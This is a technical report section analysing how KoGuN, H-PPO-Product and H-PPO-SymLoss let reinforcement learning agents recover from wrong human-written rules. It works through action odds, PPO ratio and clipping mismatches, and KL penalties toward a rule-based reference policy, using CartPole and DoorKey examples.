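### How firmly a rule holds at temperature 0.1

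With two actions, the odds between them depend only on the difference between their scores. Suppose a rule fires at full strength for the first action, p = (1, 0), and the refine module is neutral, p′ = (0.5, 0.5). If the rules' share is 0.7, the scores differ by 0.7, which the temperature scales to 7, so the odds in favour of the rule's action are e⁷, or about 1,100 to 1. Even if the refine module opposes the rule as strongly as it can, p′ = (0, 1), the difference is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and the odds are e⁴, or about 55 to 1.

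| Rules' share | Point in training | Refine module neutral | Refine module fully opposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | start | 1,100 to 1 for the rule | 55 to 1 for the rule |
| 0.5 | one third | 150 to 1 for the rule | even |
| 0.3 | two thirds | 20 to 1 for the rule | 55 to 1 against the rule |
| 0.1 | end | 2.7 to 1 for the rule | 3,000 to 1 against the rule |

The refine module therefore cannot overturn a rule that fires at full strength during the first third of training, whatever it has learned. At the end of training, a difference of 0.11 between the module's own two preferences is enough to overturn such a rule.

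Until the share falls, the agent also gets little evidence that a wrong rule is wrong. At odds of 1,100 to 1, it tries the other action about once in 1,100 visits. KoGuN updates its policy every 128 steps, so even if the rule fired fully at every step, only about one batch in nine would contain the other action. The agent also learns little from taking the rule's action, because when a policy nearly always takes one action, its average return is almost equal to that action's value. The action's advantage therefore stays close to zero, however bad the action is.

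These odds correspond to a confidence ρ of about 0.999 on the measure used for SR-DQN, for which Veronese and colleagues chose 0.8. They are also a much stronger bias than the one in H-PPO-Product, the 2026 method that reweights action sampling. A rule that fires at half strength is much easier to overcome, because its initial odds are about 33 to 1. Much of KoGuN's tolerance for bad advice may therefore depend on membership functions that seldom reach 1.

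The rule could also lose strength through its trainable weights. At the initial share, a refine module that fully opposes the rule overrides it once the rule's strength falls from 1 to below 0.43. The learning rate was 0.0001, and the Adam optimiser normally moves a parameter by no more than about that amount per step. If the rule's overall weight and the weight on one precondition fall together, the change takes at least roughly 3,500 gradient steps, all in the same direction. This is slow, and it requires the evidence that the policy rarely collects.

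Gaps in the rules don't cause this problem. Where no rule fires, the refine module alone determines the action probabilities. At a share of 0.3, it can raise the odds of one action over another to at most 20 to 1, so the agent keeps exploring in those states early in training.

A wrong rule also does less harm in tasks with continuous actions, such as setting the thrust of an engine. In these tasks, KoGuN converts a rule's strength into an action value and draws the action from a normal distribution with mean w₁p + w₂p′. If the rules give 1 and the refine module gives 0, the mean falls from 0.7 at the start of training to 0.1 at the end. The temperature isn't used, so a wrong rule shifts the average action without making the alternatives nearly impossible, as long as the distribution is wide enough to reach them.

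### Two doubtful rules in CartPole

Zhang and colleagues tested KoGuN on CartPole, FlappyBird and two versions of LunarLander, one with discrete actions and one with continuous actions. In CartPole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole hinged on top of it. An episode ends when the pole leans more than 15 degrees or the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre. The agent had six rules, four of which soundly push the cart toward the side to which the pole is falling. The other two are meant to keep the cart in range. One pushes the cart right when the pole is nearly upright and still and the cart is left of centre and moving left. The other is its mirror image.

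These last two rules probably point the wrong way. A linear controller that keeps the pole up and the cart near the centre applies the force

$$F = k_1 x + k_2 \dot{x} + k_3\theta + k_4\dot{\theta}$$

where x is the cart's position, θ is the pole's angle, and a dot marks a speed. Everything counts as positive to the right, and the controller is stable only if all four constants are positive. With the pole upright and the cart drifting left, the formula therefore gives a push to the *left*. That push tips the pole to the right, and the cart can then travel right to stay underneath it. The rule's push to the right tips the pole to the left, after which the balancing rules call for pushes to the left and carry the cart further out.

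Zhang and colleagues say only that the rules are "not well-crafted". If the two rules are wrong, CartPole is an unplanned test of recovery from faulty rules. The test is fairly mild, because four sound rules cover the more urgent part of the task.

### What the experiments and ablations isolate

KoGuN converged after far fewer updates than plain PPO on all four tasks, although the rules performed poorly when they controlled the agent on their own. Zhang and colleagues present these results as learning curves over five runs, without a table of scores, and their main claim is that KoGuN learns faster.

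The KoGuN experiments also included a harder version of CartPole, in which the agent received its accumulated reward only every 50, 100 or 250 steps. An untrained agent usually drops the pole long before then, so it seldom receives any reward. As the delay grew, plain PPO hardly learned, while KoGuN still found effective policies. At a delay of 250 steps, roughly half of the 128-step batches contain no reward even when the agent balances the pole perfectly. The rules helped by keeping episodes going long enough to reach the first reward.

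In CartPole ablations, KoGuN learned faster with trainable rule weights than with fixed ones. The rules also performed better as training went on when they were run on their own at intervals. This improvement is direct evidence that learned weights can repair a rule set. Training may have gradually weakened the two doubtful rules, or it may only have tuned the balancing rules better. Zhang and colleagues do not report how individual weights changed.

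The other ablation compared the two designs of the refine module on all four tasks, and the hypernetwork did better overall. Because both versions had a refine module, the comparison does not measure how much refinement contributes. No experiment removed the module or held the rules' share constant, so the ablations isolate only one of KoGuN's three ways to recover, the learned weights, and only in CartPole. The arithmetic above suggests that the falling share matters at least as much, because without it a refine module could never override a full-strength rule whose weights stayed near 1.

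### Later tests and learned shares

*Integrating Suboptimal Human Knowledge with Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Multiagent Systems* applies fuzzy human rules to large groups of agents and lets the agents decide how to use the rules. Two other papers used KoGuN as a baseline, but reduced it to an ordinary policy network that receives the suggested actions as extra input. That version lacks the fuzzy rules, the trainable rule weights and the weighted sum in which the rules' share falls.

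*Heterogeneous Knowledge for Augmented Modular Reinforcement Learning* tested the reduced KoGuN with advice from hand-written rules, a policy trained to unlock doors and a database of recorded episodes. On the 8 × 8 DoorKey grid, it averaged a reward of 0.03, against 0.01 for plain PPO and 0.94 for the paper's own system, AMRL, which had the same advice. AMRL mixes the advisers' action probabilities directly into the policy, using learned weights. A network that receives the advice only as input must first learn what it means, which is hard with DoorKey's sparse reward. In a lava-crossing task where plain PPO already reached 0.62, the reduced KoGuN matched AMRL at 0.90. The full KoGuN's direct path from rule to action seems to matter most when reward is rare.

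The same paper added up to five advisers that give every action equal preference. On the 8 × 8 grid, the reduced KoGuN's average fell from 0.22 to 0.02 over 300,000 steps, with large differences between runs, while on a 6 × 6 grid it stayed at 0.93. Such advisers dilute good advice without contradicting it, so the test does not show how KoGuN handles wrong rules.

Chiu, Tuan and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible Attention-Based Multi-Policy Fusion for Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave their agents advice in the form of simple programs such as "pick up the key", none of which could complete a task alone. They trained agents on a 5 × 5 DoorKey grid and tested them on an 8 × 8 grid without further training. The reduced KoGuN scored 0.77, compared with 0.29 for an agent without advice. The advice sometimes hurt performance with a simulated robot arm. When agents trained to push an object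 to nearby goals were tested on goals up to five times as far away, the reduced KoGuN scored 0.63, compared with 0.87 without advice. The advice was to move straight to the object and then straight to the goal, which is a poor plan when the arm has to get behind the object to push it.

Chiu and colleagues also object that adding new advice to KoGuN means retraining the whole network. This applies to their version, in which every adviser adds an input. In the original KoGuN with discrete actions, the preferences have one entry per action regardless of the number of rules, so a new rule fits the existing network, although the refine module may need time to adjust to it.

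KIAN, a system by Chiu and colleagues, learns how much weight to give each adviser in each state, and H2RL, a later system, learns a gate between logic and network. Learned weights can respond to evidence that a rule is bad, which KoGuN's schedule cannot do, but they can also drift for reasons unrelated to the quality of the advice. Many algorithms reward randomness in the policy to encourage exploration, and Chiu and colleagues prove that maximising randomness alone shifts nearly all the weight to the most random adviser. That adviser is usually the agent's own untrained policy, so a precise and correct rule can lose its influence before it helps the agent. KIAN corrects for this by letting training soften the advisers' preferences. On two of the robot tasks Chiu and colleagues tested, the system without this correction did worse than an agent with no advice.

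## H-PPO-Product: rules that reweight action sampling

H-PPO-Product adapts SR-DQN's weighted action choices to PPO. Its rules at most double the odds that the network gives an action, whereas in KoGuN, a rule that fires at full strength early in training gives its suggested action odds of about 1,100 to 1. The rules change only how the agent samples actions while it collects experience, and their influence shrinks on a schedule. How well the agent can unlearn a wrong suggestion depends less on how strongly the rules affect sampling than on a detail of the PPO update that the published description leaves unclear.

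### The algorithm line by line

Murari and colleagues give pseudocode for a single decision, in state s at time step t:

1. The policy network computes its ordinary action probabilities, π_θ(a | s).
2. The schedule sets the current influence of the rules, ε_t.
3. Every action starts with a multiplier of 1. If the rules suggest the action, its multiplier becomes 1 + λε_t, where the constant λ, at most 1, expresses trust in the rules.
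4. The algorithm multiplies each probability by its multiplier and divides by the total, so that the results sum to 1.
5. The agent samples its action from these guided probabilities.
6. The algorithm returns the action, the logarithm of its guided probability, the entropy (a measure of randomness) of the guided probabilities, and the value forecast V(s).

Let b stand for the product λε_t, and P for the total probability that the network gives to the suggested actions. Steps 3 and 4 then turn the network's probability π_θ for an action into the guided probability π̃:

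$$\tilde\pi = \frac{1+b}{1+bP}\,\pi_\theta \ \text{ if the rules suggest the action}, \qquad \tilde\pi = \frac{1}{1+bP}\,\pi_\theta \ \text{ if they do not}$$

The divisor 1 + bP is the total from step 4.

When no rule applies, every multiplier is 1 and the agent follows the plain network. It also does so when the rules suggest every action, because the multipliers cancel. In DoorKey, matching "goto" with turning left, turning right and moving forward would raise the probability of each from 0.20 to 0.25 at full strength and lower "pick up" and "toggle" to 0.125. This helps somewhat once the door is open, but it doesn't favor any direction.

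### At most a factor of two

Since b and P cannot exceed 1, the divisor cannot exceed 2. An action the rules do not suggest therefore keeps at least half the probability the network gave it, and the probability of a suggested action can at most double. Murari and colleagues do not work out what this means for exploration, but it can be derived from the formulas.

Suppose an agent chooses among five equally likely actions, as in DoorKey with an untrained network, and the rules suggest one of them. The last two columns below show how always-right and always-wrong rules affect a path that requires ten specific actions in a row.

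| b | Suggested action | Each other action | Path with right rules | Path with wrong rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 165 times likelier | 6.2 times rarer |
| 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 22 times likelier | 2.6 times rarer |
| 0.2 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 4.2 times likelier | 1.5 times rarer |
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | no change | no change |

SR-DQN's random choices, at the setting its designers used, made the same path about 9,500 times more likely or 110 times less likely. H-PPO-Product gives up much of the possible gain but greatly reduces the risk. If a rule suggests the wrong action at full strength, the agent needs on average six visits to the state before it tries the right one, compared with five without any rule.

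Some wrong rules slow the agent only slightly. One example is the premature pickup rule, which recommends taking a key that is still several cells away. At full strength, it lowers the combined probability of the three movement actions from 0.60 to 0.50, so the agent needs an average of 2 steps to make a move instead of 1.67, or 20% more.

The balance between gain and loss is less favourable once the network favours some actions over others. At full strength, a right suggestion multiplies the probability of the right action by 2/(1 + P), where P is the network's probability for the suggested action, while a wrong one divides it by 1 + P. The possible gain is larger than the possible loss only while P is below about 0.41. If the network already gives 0.9 to the wrong action that the rules suggest, the divisor is 1.9, and over ten such decisions the rules make the right path about 600 times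 less likely. The limit is a factor of 2 per decision, or 1,024 over ten. The network is still the bigger obstacle in this case, because it gives each of the other four actions a probability of only about 0.025, which the rule then roughly halves.

### When the guidance ends

The influence of the rules follows a straight line down to a floor:

$$\varepsilon_t = \max(\varepsilon_i - t\,\varepsilon_r,\ \varepsilon_f)$$

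In the main experiments ε_r is 0.4 and ε_f is 0. The value of ε_r makes sense only as a fraction of training. If t counted the agent's steps, as the pseudocode implies, an influence that started at 1 would fall to 0.6, then 0.2, then zero within the first few steps of a run of millions. Veronese and colleagues define the same symbol for SR-DQN as the share of the run after which ε reaches its final value. On this reading, H-PPO-Product's guidance reaches zero 40% of the way through training.

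Murari and colleagues are very unlikely to have applied the formula literally, with t running from 0 to 1 over the whole of training. The influence would then end at 0.6 and never reach the floor, so the floors of 0, 0.2 and 0.4 that they also compared would have produced identical schedules. The starting value printed in the appendix, ε_i = 0, also needs correcting, because it would switch the rules off from the first step in the standard version. The intended value is almost certainly 1, as in SR-DQN.

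The shortest DoorKey run lasted 5 million steps and the longest 100 million, so the guidance would have ended after 2 million steps in the shortest and 40 million in the longest. A longer run therefore also keeps a wrong rule active for longer. The learning rate falls linearly to zero during training, so by the time the guidance ends, the run has used 64% of its total learning rate (the sum over all steps), leaving 36% for correcting any bad behavior the rules have caused.

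Murari and colleagues give no value for λ. The formulas depend only on the product of λ and ε_t, so the figures for b = 1 are upper limits that the real system may never have reached. With λ = 0.5, for instance, the agent would start with the values in the second row of the table above.

### Which policy belongs in the ratio

The factor of two limits how far the rules can shift a single decision from the current network's policy, but not their total influence over training. This is because the network trains on actions sampled from the reweighted policy, and the rules then reweight the updated network's policy.

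*Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) points out that PPO's ratio of new to old probability both scales each sample's gradient and determines whether clipping removes it. The ratio normally starts each round at exactly 1 because the data was collected using the same network that is about to be updated. In H-PPO-Product, the data is collected using the guided policy, so the ratio can start at a different value.

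The pseudocode returns the guided log-probability, which a PPO implementation would normally store for the denominator of the probability ratio. In the paper's objective, the numerator uses the plain network π_θ and the denominator uses an "older policy" that collected the trajectories. Together, these give a ratio of plain to guided probabilities. But a program could just as easily guide both the numerator and the denominator, or neither, and Murari and colleagues do not discuss the difference. The analysis of the three versions below is this report's own, based on their formulas and their clipping range of 0.2.

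### Plain network over guided policy

With five equally likely actions and b = 1, the mixed ratio starts at 0.20/0.33 = 0.6 for the suggested action and at 0.20/0.17 = 1.2 for the others. Before the network has changed at all, PPO treats it as if it had already moved away from the policy that collected the data.

| | Suggested action | Each other action |
|---|---|---|
| Network's probability | 0.20 | 0.20 |
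| Guided probability | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Starting ratio | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Range that clipping allows | 0.27 to 0.40 | 0.13 to 0.20 |
| Effect of a positive advantage | raises the probability | none |
| Effect of a negative advantage | none | lowers the probability |

Clipping blocks only changes that would push the ratio further out of range, as *KLip-PPO* (2026) shows case by case. Here the clipping range is set around the guided policy, so it allows changes that bring the network closer to the rules and blocks those that take it further away. When the suggested action turns out badly, its ratio of 0.6 is already below 0.8, so the sample has no effect. When another action turns out well, its ratio is already at the upper edge, so raising it further doesn't increase the objective.

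Suppose the suggested action is worthless and one of the other four always succeeds. Only failures of the remaining three actions still produce a gradient. Those three lose probability, and the suggested action and the right action gain equally, so the odds between these two remain unchanged.

In this version, chance alone can make a suggested action more likely. If an action is neither better nor worse than average, its estimated advantage is sometimes positive and sometimes negative. PPO counts only the positive estimates until the action's probability reaches the lower edge of the range, at 0.27. In the next round, the guided policy starts from the new network and the range moves up. At b = 1, this could raise an average action's probability to about 0.6 before the positive and negative estimates balance. It could happen before the agent has earned any reward, because Murari and colleagues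 rescale the advantages in each batch to a standard size, which turns tiny errors in the value forecast into full-sized signals. The network can therefore come to favor suggested actions without any evidence for them, which is a useful head start only if the rules are right.

The blocking weakens as the guidance fades. The suggested action starts below the clipping range while

$$\frac{1 + bP}{1 + b} < 0.8$$

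With P = 0.2, this holds while b is above one third. The other actions start above the range while bP exceeds 0.2. The time each signal stays blocked therefore depends on the probability the network already gives to the wrong suggestion.

| Network's probability for the wrong suggestion | PPO ignores its failures while b is above | PPO ignores successes of the right action while b is above |
|---|---|---|
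| 0.1 | 0.29 | never ignored |
| 0.2 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| 0.6 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | never ignored | 0.22 |

The network cannot learn from the failures of a wrong suggestion when it gives that suggestion little probability, or from the successes of the alternative when it already gives the suggestion a high probability. When the wrong suggestion has a probability of 0.4, both signals are missing until b falls below 0.5. Once b is below 0.2, neither signal is blocked at the start of a round, whatever probabilities the network assigns.

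If λ is 1 and the guidance ends 40% of the way through training, b falls below one third after 27% of the run and below 0.2 after 32%. So even this version would only delay the correction of a wrong rule, not prevent it. With λ at 0.2 or less, the problem would not arise. Updates for other states can also change a blocked probability.

Language-model training has a milder form of the same mismatch. One program often generates the text and another computes the gradients, and rounding makes their probabilities differ slightly even when both use the same weights. Wu and Xu (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*, measured this in a 7-billion-parameter model. Before any training, the ratio differed from 1 by more than 0.05, a quarter of the usual clipping range, for 11.5% of sampled tokens (words or pieces of words). In the DoorKey example, the ratio for the suggested action starts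 0.4 away from 1, twice the clipping range.

### Guidance on both sides

If the program also applies the multipliers to the new network's probabilities, the ratio starts at 1, so clipping initially blocks no updates. Multiplying a probability by 1 + b before rescaling is the same as adding log(1 + b), which is at most 0.69, to the network's raw score for that action. The network can fully cancel a wrong suggestion by lowering that score by the same amount.

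This training is ordinary PPO applied to the guided policy. Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, prove the corresponding result for hard masks, that an update using the masked probabilities throughout gives a correct policy gradient for the masked policy. Their proof requires only that the probabilities vary smoothly with the network's parameters, which is also true with a multiplier. Unlike a mask, which sets the gradient for a forbidden action's score to zero, a multiplier of at most 2 leaves every score trainable.

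In the example with one successful action, the agent samples the wrong suggestion twice as often as any other failing action, so the wrong suggestion now receives twice the downward push. Extra attempts at a bad action therefore help the agent unlearn it.

The drawback is that training improves the guided policy, but the agent must eventually act without the guidance. Suppose the rules are right and the agent has learned to take the suggested action with probability 0.95 at b = 1. Without the multiplier, the same network would take it with probability 0.905. If the rules are wrong and the agent has reduced the probability of the suggested action to 0.10, removing the multiplier lowers it to 0.05. Removing the guidance therefore hurts performance slightly when the rules are right and improves it when they are wrong.

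Removing a stronger aid suddenly does more damage. Huang and Ontañón trained PPO agents to gather resources in a small strategy game, using a mask that removed most invalid choices. The agents reached a return of 40 on every map. When the mask was removed after training, the return fell to 33.5 on the smallest map and 17.4 on the largest. H-PPO-Product withdraws a much weaker aid over thousands of update rounds (about 3,900 in the shortest DoorKey run), and the network can adjust during that time.

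### Guidance on neither side

A program could also store the plain network's log-probability and leave the guidance out of the update. The ratio again starts at 1, so PPO still learns from the failures that wrong suggestions cause. But the batch contains more suggested actions than the plain network would have produced, and the update does not correct for this.

The error matters when the value forecast is off. For example, an agent might visit a state 600 times where all five actions lead to the same result, one unit better than forecast. The update should not favor any action over the others. At full strength, however, the batch contains 200 samples of the suggested action and about 100 of each of the others, where the plain network would have produced 120 of each. The total push on the suggested action's score is 200 − 120 = +80, and on each of the others 100 − 120 = −20, so the suggested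 action gains only because the agent tried it more often.

When the forecast is too high, the same error counts against the suggested action. In a task with a single reward at the end, the forecast is usually too low just after the first successes, so any useless step the rules suggested would gain more than it should. With guidance on both sides, the expected count rises to 200 along with the actual one, and these undeserved changes cancel out.

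### Tests of similar mismatches, and a repair

No published experiment compares these versions of H-PPO-Product, but two studies tested related mismatches. In their strategy game, Huang and Ontañón ran a "naive" variant that sampled actions from the masked probabilities but computed the gradient from the unmasked ones. This resembles the two versions that train the plain network on guided samples. On the largest map, the naive agents took 49% of the training time to reach a return of 40, compared with 18% for agents with consistent masks. On the smallest map, the naive agents took 12% and the others 9%, but the naive agents eventually reached higher returns because they learned to fetch resources from the far side of the map. The policy also changed far more between updates under naive masking. A mask distorts sampling much more than a doubling does, so these figures probably overstate the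 risk for H-PPO-Product.

Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman (2021), in *Batch size-invariance for policy optimization*, explain why such mismatches cause trouble. PPO's old policy does two separate jobs. It corrects for the fact that another policy collected the data, and it marks the point from which clipping measures how far the network has moved. Only the first job requires the policy that actually collected the data. Their decoupled objective gives each job its own policy. Applied to H-PPO-Product, it would read

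$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\frac{\pi_{old}}{\tilde\pi_{old}}\,\min\left(\rho_t\hat{A}_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right)\right], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{old}}$$

where π_old is the plain network before the update and π̃_old its guided version. The fraction in front corrects for the guided sampling, with weights of 0.6 and 1.2 in the running example. The ratio inside the clip starts at 1, so PPO blocks neither the failures of a wrong suggestion nor the successes of the right action. The factor-of-two limit also keeps the weights between one half and two, so no single sample can dominate a batch. The program would only have to store two log-probabilities per step instead of one.

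Hilton and colleagues tested the idea by training PPO on 16 video games with data that was several rounds old. When the ratio ignored which policy had collected the data, training became highly unstable even after short delays. When the data-collecting policy was used both to correct for the old data and to limit the size of each update, learning was slower than necessary. The decoupled version lost little performance until the data was about eight rounds old, or more than 500,000 steps. The first arrangement corresponds to H-PPO-Product with guidance on neither side of the ratio, and the second to H-PPO-Product with the mixed ratio, although the mismatch in these tests came from old data instead of rules.

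### Which version the experiments used

Murari and colleagues link to no code, and no public release has turned up to settle the matter. One indirect clue is that the names of the training settings in their appendix match those in *ppo_continuous_action.py*, a script from CleanRL, a collection of compact reinforcement learning programs. In that script, a single function returns an action, its log-probability, the entropy and the value estimate, the same four outputs in the same order as in the H-PPO-Product pseudocode. The script calls this function both when the agent acts and during the update, but uses the entropy only in the update.

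If Murari and colleagues placed the guidance inside such a function, it would enter both halves of the ratio, and wrong suggestions would be the easiest to unlearn. The pseudocode's entropy calculation also suggests they did, since sampling an action does not require it. But their loss formula contains the entropy of the plain network, and their ratio has the plain network in the numerator. The question cannot be settled from their learning curves, because with mostly correct rules all three versions push the network in a useful direction.

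Anyone reimplementing the method can check for the mixed ratio, which has guidance on only one side, by computing the ratios before the first gradient step of a round. Every ratio is exactly 1 at that point if guidance is on both sides or neither. If the ratio is mixed, with guidance at full strength and an untrained network, about a third of the samples from states with one suggested action would already lie outside the clipping range.

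## H-PPO-SymLoss: rules as a term in the training loss

In H-PPO-SymLoss, the network alone chooses every action, and the rules are used only when PPO updates the network on the finished batch. PPO's old policy is therefore the policy that collected the data, which avoids the mismatch that complicates H-PPO-Product. An extra term in the loss compares the network with a fixed policy derived from the rules.

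Murari and colleagues give the formulas for this term but do not derive its gradients. The gradients, thresholds and worked examples below are original to this report.

### The reference policy and the added term

The reference policy turns the rules into a probability for each action. A confidence η between 0 and 1 sets the weights, just as ρ does for the random choices in SR-DQN:

$$\pi_{ref}(a \mid s) = \frac{w(a \mid s)}{\sum_{a'} w(a' \mid s)}, \qquad w(a \mid s) = \begin{cases}\eta & \text{if the rules suggest } a\\ 1-\eta & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

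Murari and colleagues do not report their value of η. With η = 0.8, as in SR-DQN, and one suggested action out of five, the reference probabilities are again 0.5 for the suggested action and 0.125 for each of the others.

The added term has the same form as PPO's clipped objective, with the reference policy in place of the old one:

$$L^{sym} = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left[\min\left(\rho^{sym}_t\hat{A}_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho^{sym}_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right)\right], \qquad \rho^{sym}_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{ref}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

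The full loss is L_PPO − Θ L^sym. Training minimises this loss, which pushes L^sym up. The weight Θ falls linearly from 1 to 0. As in H-PPO-Product, the units of its decay rate (0.4) are unclear. If they are read the same way, the term disappears 40% of the way through training.

The reference policy's ratio acts as a weight on each sample, small for actions the rules favour and large for the rest. Unlike PPO's ratio, it does not measure how much the network has changed since it collected the data, because the reference policy chose none of the actions.

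### Which samples produce a gradient

An untrained network gives each of the five actions a probability of 0.20. The ratio is 0.20/0.5 = 0.4 for the suggested action and 0.20/0.125 = 1.6 for each of the others. Both ratios are outside the clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2, so the term has a gradient only where the update would bring the network closer to the reference policy.

| Sampled action | Result | Effect of the added term | Its weight | Total weight with PPO at Θ = 1 |
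|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested | better than expected | raises the probability | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| Suggested | worse than expected | none | 0 | 1 |
| Not suggested | better than expected | none | 0 | 1 |
| Not suggested | worse than expected | lowers the probability | 1.6 | 2.6 |

The last column takes PPO's own gradient as 1, its value at the start of a round. The mixed ratio in H-PPO-Product produces a similar pattern, but it removes information from that method's only policy objective. H-PPO-SymLoss keeps the ordinary PPO objective, which still uses all four kinds of sample.

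If a suggested action turns out badly, the term therefore neither raises nor lowers its probability. The agent must unlearn a wrong rule through ordinary PPO updates.

Suppose one of the five actions always earns a reward of 1 and the other four, including the suggested one, earn nothing. The table below gives the average push on each action's raw score when all five start out equally likely.

| Action | PPO alone | Added term at Θ = 1 | Total |
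|---|---|---|---|
| Right action | +0.160 | +0.038 | +0.198 |
| Wrong suggestion | −0.040 | +0.038 | −0.002 |
| Each other useless action | −0.040 | −0.026 | −0.066 |

The added term lowers the probability of the three useless actions that the rules do not suggest, and the right action and the wrong suggestion benefit equally from this. The wrong suggestion's score hardly falls at first, but the right action still gains on it exactly as fast as it would under PPO alone.

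With exact advantages, the term never directly penalizes the right action. A policy that always takes the right action remains optimal for any value of Θ.

### What noisy advantages change

In practice, advantages are estimates, and clipping treats errors in the two directions differently. The clipping thresholds are 1.2 and 0.8 times each reference probability.

| Action | Successes count while its probability is below | Failures count while its probability is above |
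|---|---|---|
| Suggested | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Not suggested, when a rule applies | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Any action, when no rule applies | 0.24 | 0.16 |

Before the agent's first success, the term should in principle contribute almost nothing. The advantages carry no information about the task yet, so the term cannot distinguish good suggestions from bad ones. It also does not make the agent try suggested actions more often, whereas H-PPO-Product does so from the first step.

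However, rescaling the advantages causes trouble here, as it can in H-PPO-Product. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) warns that under sparse rewards this rescaling can amplify noise until it outweighs the entropy bonus and exploration stalls. In H-PPO-SymLoss, the noise also favors the suggested action while that action's probability is below 0.40, because the term then counts only overestimates of its advantage and only underestimates of the other actions' advantages. If both kinds of error are equally common, they can raise the suggested action's probability from 0.20 to about 0.40, where they begin to cancel out. The entropy bonus (coefficient 0.01) is far too weak to prevent this. The drift happens whether the rule is right or wrong, though it is slow compared with reweighted sampling.

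Noise in the advantage estimates matters again once the agent has found a good action that the rules do not suggest. If that action has a probability of 0.9, its ratio is 0.9/0.125 = 7.2. The added term ignores every positive advantage estimate for the action and multiplies every negative one by 7.2. Suppose that the right action earns 1, all others earn 0, and the estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. At Θ = 1, the two objectives balance when the right action's probability is about 0.87. Once Θ falls below roughly 0.63, PPO's objective outweighs the added term at every probability, so the action's probability can approach 1. If Θ decays linearly and reaches zero at 40% of the run, this happens after about 15% of the run. Annealing Θ therefore helps the agent overrule a bad rule, although it would be unnecessary if the advantage estimates were exact.

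This problem arises because PPO's clipping places no limit on the update when the advantage is negative and the ratio is high, as Liu and Chen (2026) point out in *All-Quadrant Bounded Clipping GRPO*. This seldom does much harm in ordinary PPO because the advantages are fairly accurate and the ratio starts each round at 1. H-PPO-SymLoss lacks this protection because its ratio can stay far above 1 for as long as the agent disagrees with the rules.

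*Mastering Complex Control in MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) adds a second limit, dual clipping, that would help here. It removes the gradient from a bad result once the ratio exceeds a constant. With a constant of 3, a common choice, the added term would stop counting failures of an unsuggested action once its probability passed 0.375. The rule would then stop affecting a good action's probability well before that action became dominant. No published experiment has tried dual clipping in H-PPO-SymLoss.

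Gaps in the rules also have an effect here, unlike in H-PPO-Product. When no rule applies, every action gets the weight 1 − η, so the reference policy is uniform but the added term stays active. An action that the network takes with probability 0.9 then has a ratio of 4.5, and its failures count for much more than its successes. The term therefore discourages confident choices in states where no rule applies. Setting it to zero in those states would prevent this.

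### A plain KL penalty toward the rules

A more familiar way to keep a policy close to a reference is to penalise the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Schulman and colleagues tested KL penalties as an alternative to clipping. Their best version scored 0.74, against 0.82 for clipping. In their penalty the reference was the agent's own previous policy, which moves as the agent learns. A penalty toward the rules has a fixed reference:

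$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[r(a)\right] - \beta \sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{ref}(a)}$$

The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. For a single decision, the best policy is

$$\pi^*(a) \propto \pi_{ref}(a)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(a)}{\beta}\right)$$

*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) derives this result and traces its use in control theory to work by Todorov and Kappen in the 2000s. Dividing the formula for one action by the formula for another gives their odds. In the running example, the reference favours the wrong suggestion over the right action by 0.5 to 0.125, or 4 to 1. If the right action earns 1 more, the odds in its favour are

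$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{right})}{\pi^*(\text{wrong})} = \frac{1}{4}\,e^{1/\beta}$$

These odds exceed 1 only if β is below 1/ln 4, or about 0.72. The table shows the best policy for several values of β when the other three actions also earn nothing.

| β | Right action | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.41 |
| 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | 0.9997 | 0.0002 |

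At β = 1, an agent that optimises this objective perfectly still prefers the wrong action. More experience will not change this, because the penalty depends only on the two policies and evidence against the rule does not reduce it. In H-PPO-SymLoss, by contrast, the advantage multiplies the whole added term.

For other rewards, the right action wins when β is below the reward gap divided by the logarithm of the reference odds. A derivation in *A Subgoal-driven RL Framework for Improving Long-Horizon Web Agents* (2026) shows that in a task with many steps, the action's long-run value replaces its reward. This makes mild errors persistent. Under the premature pickup rule, each useless attempt lowers the long-run value by only about 0.01 when that value is near 1, so β would have to be below about 0.007 for the agent to prefer walking to the key.

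*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) shows that when two actions earn equal reward, the reference odds between them stay the same at every β, so lowering β does not help. If a rule says to collect iron before wood and both orders take equally long, the best policy keeps preferring iron by 4 to 1. This does not reduce reward, but it could mislead anyone who takes the trained agent's preference as evidence that the order matters.

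*Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds a similar persistence in language models trained with unreliable rewards. When training includes a KL penalty, with any weight β > 0, toward a reference model that sometimes behaves badly, the probability of bad behaviour settles strictly between 0 and 1. This probability can be very small, as in the last row of the table, but it can reach zero only without the penalty.

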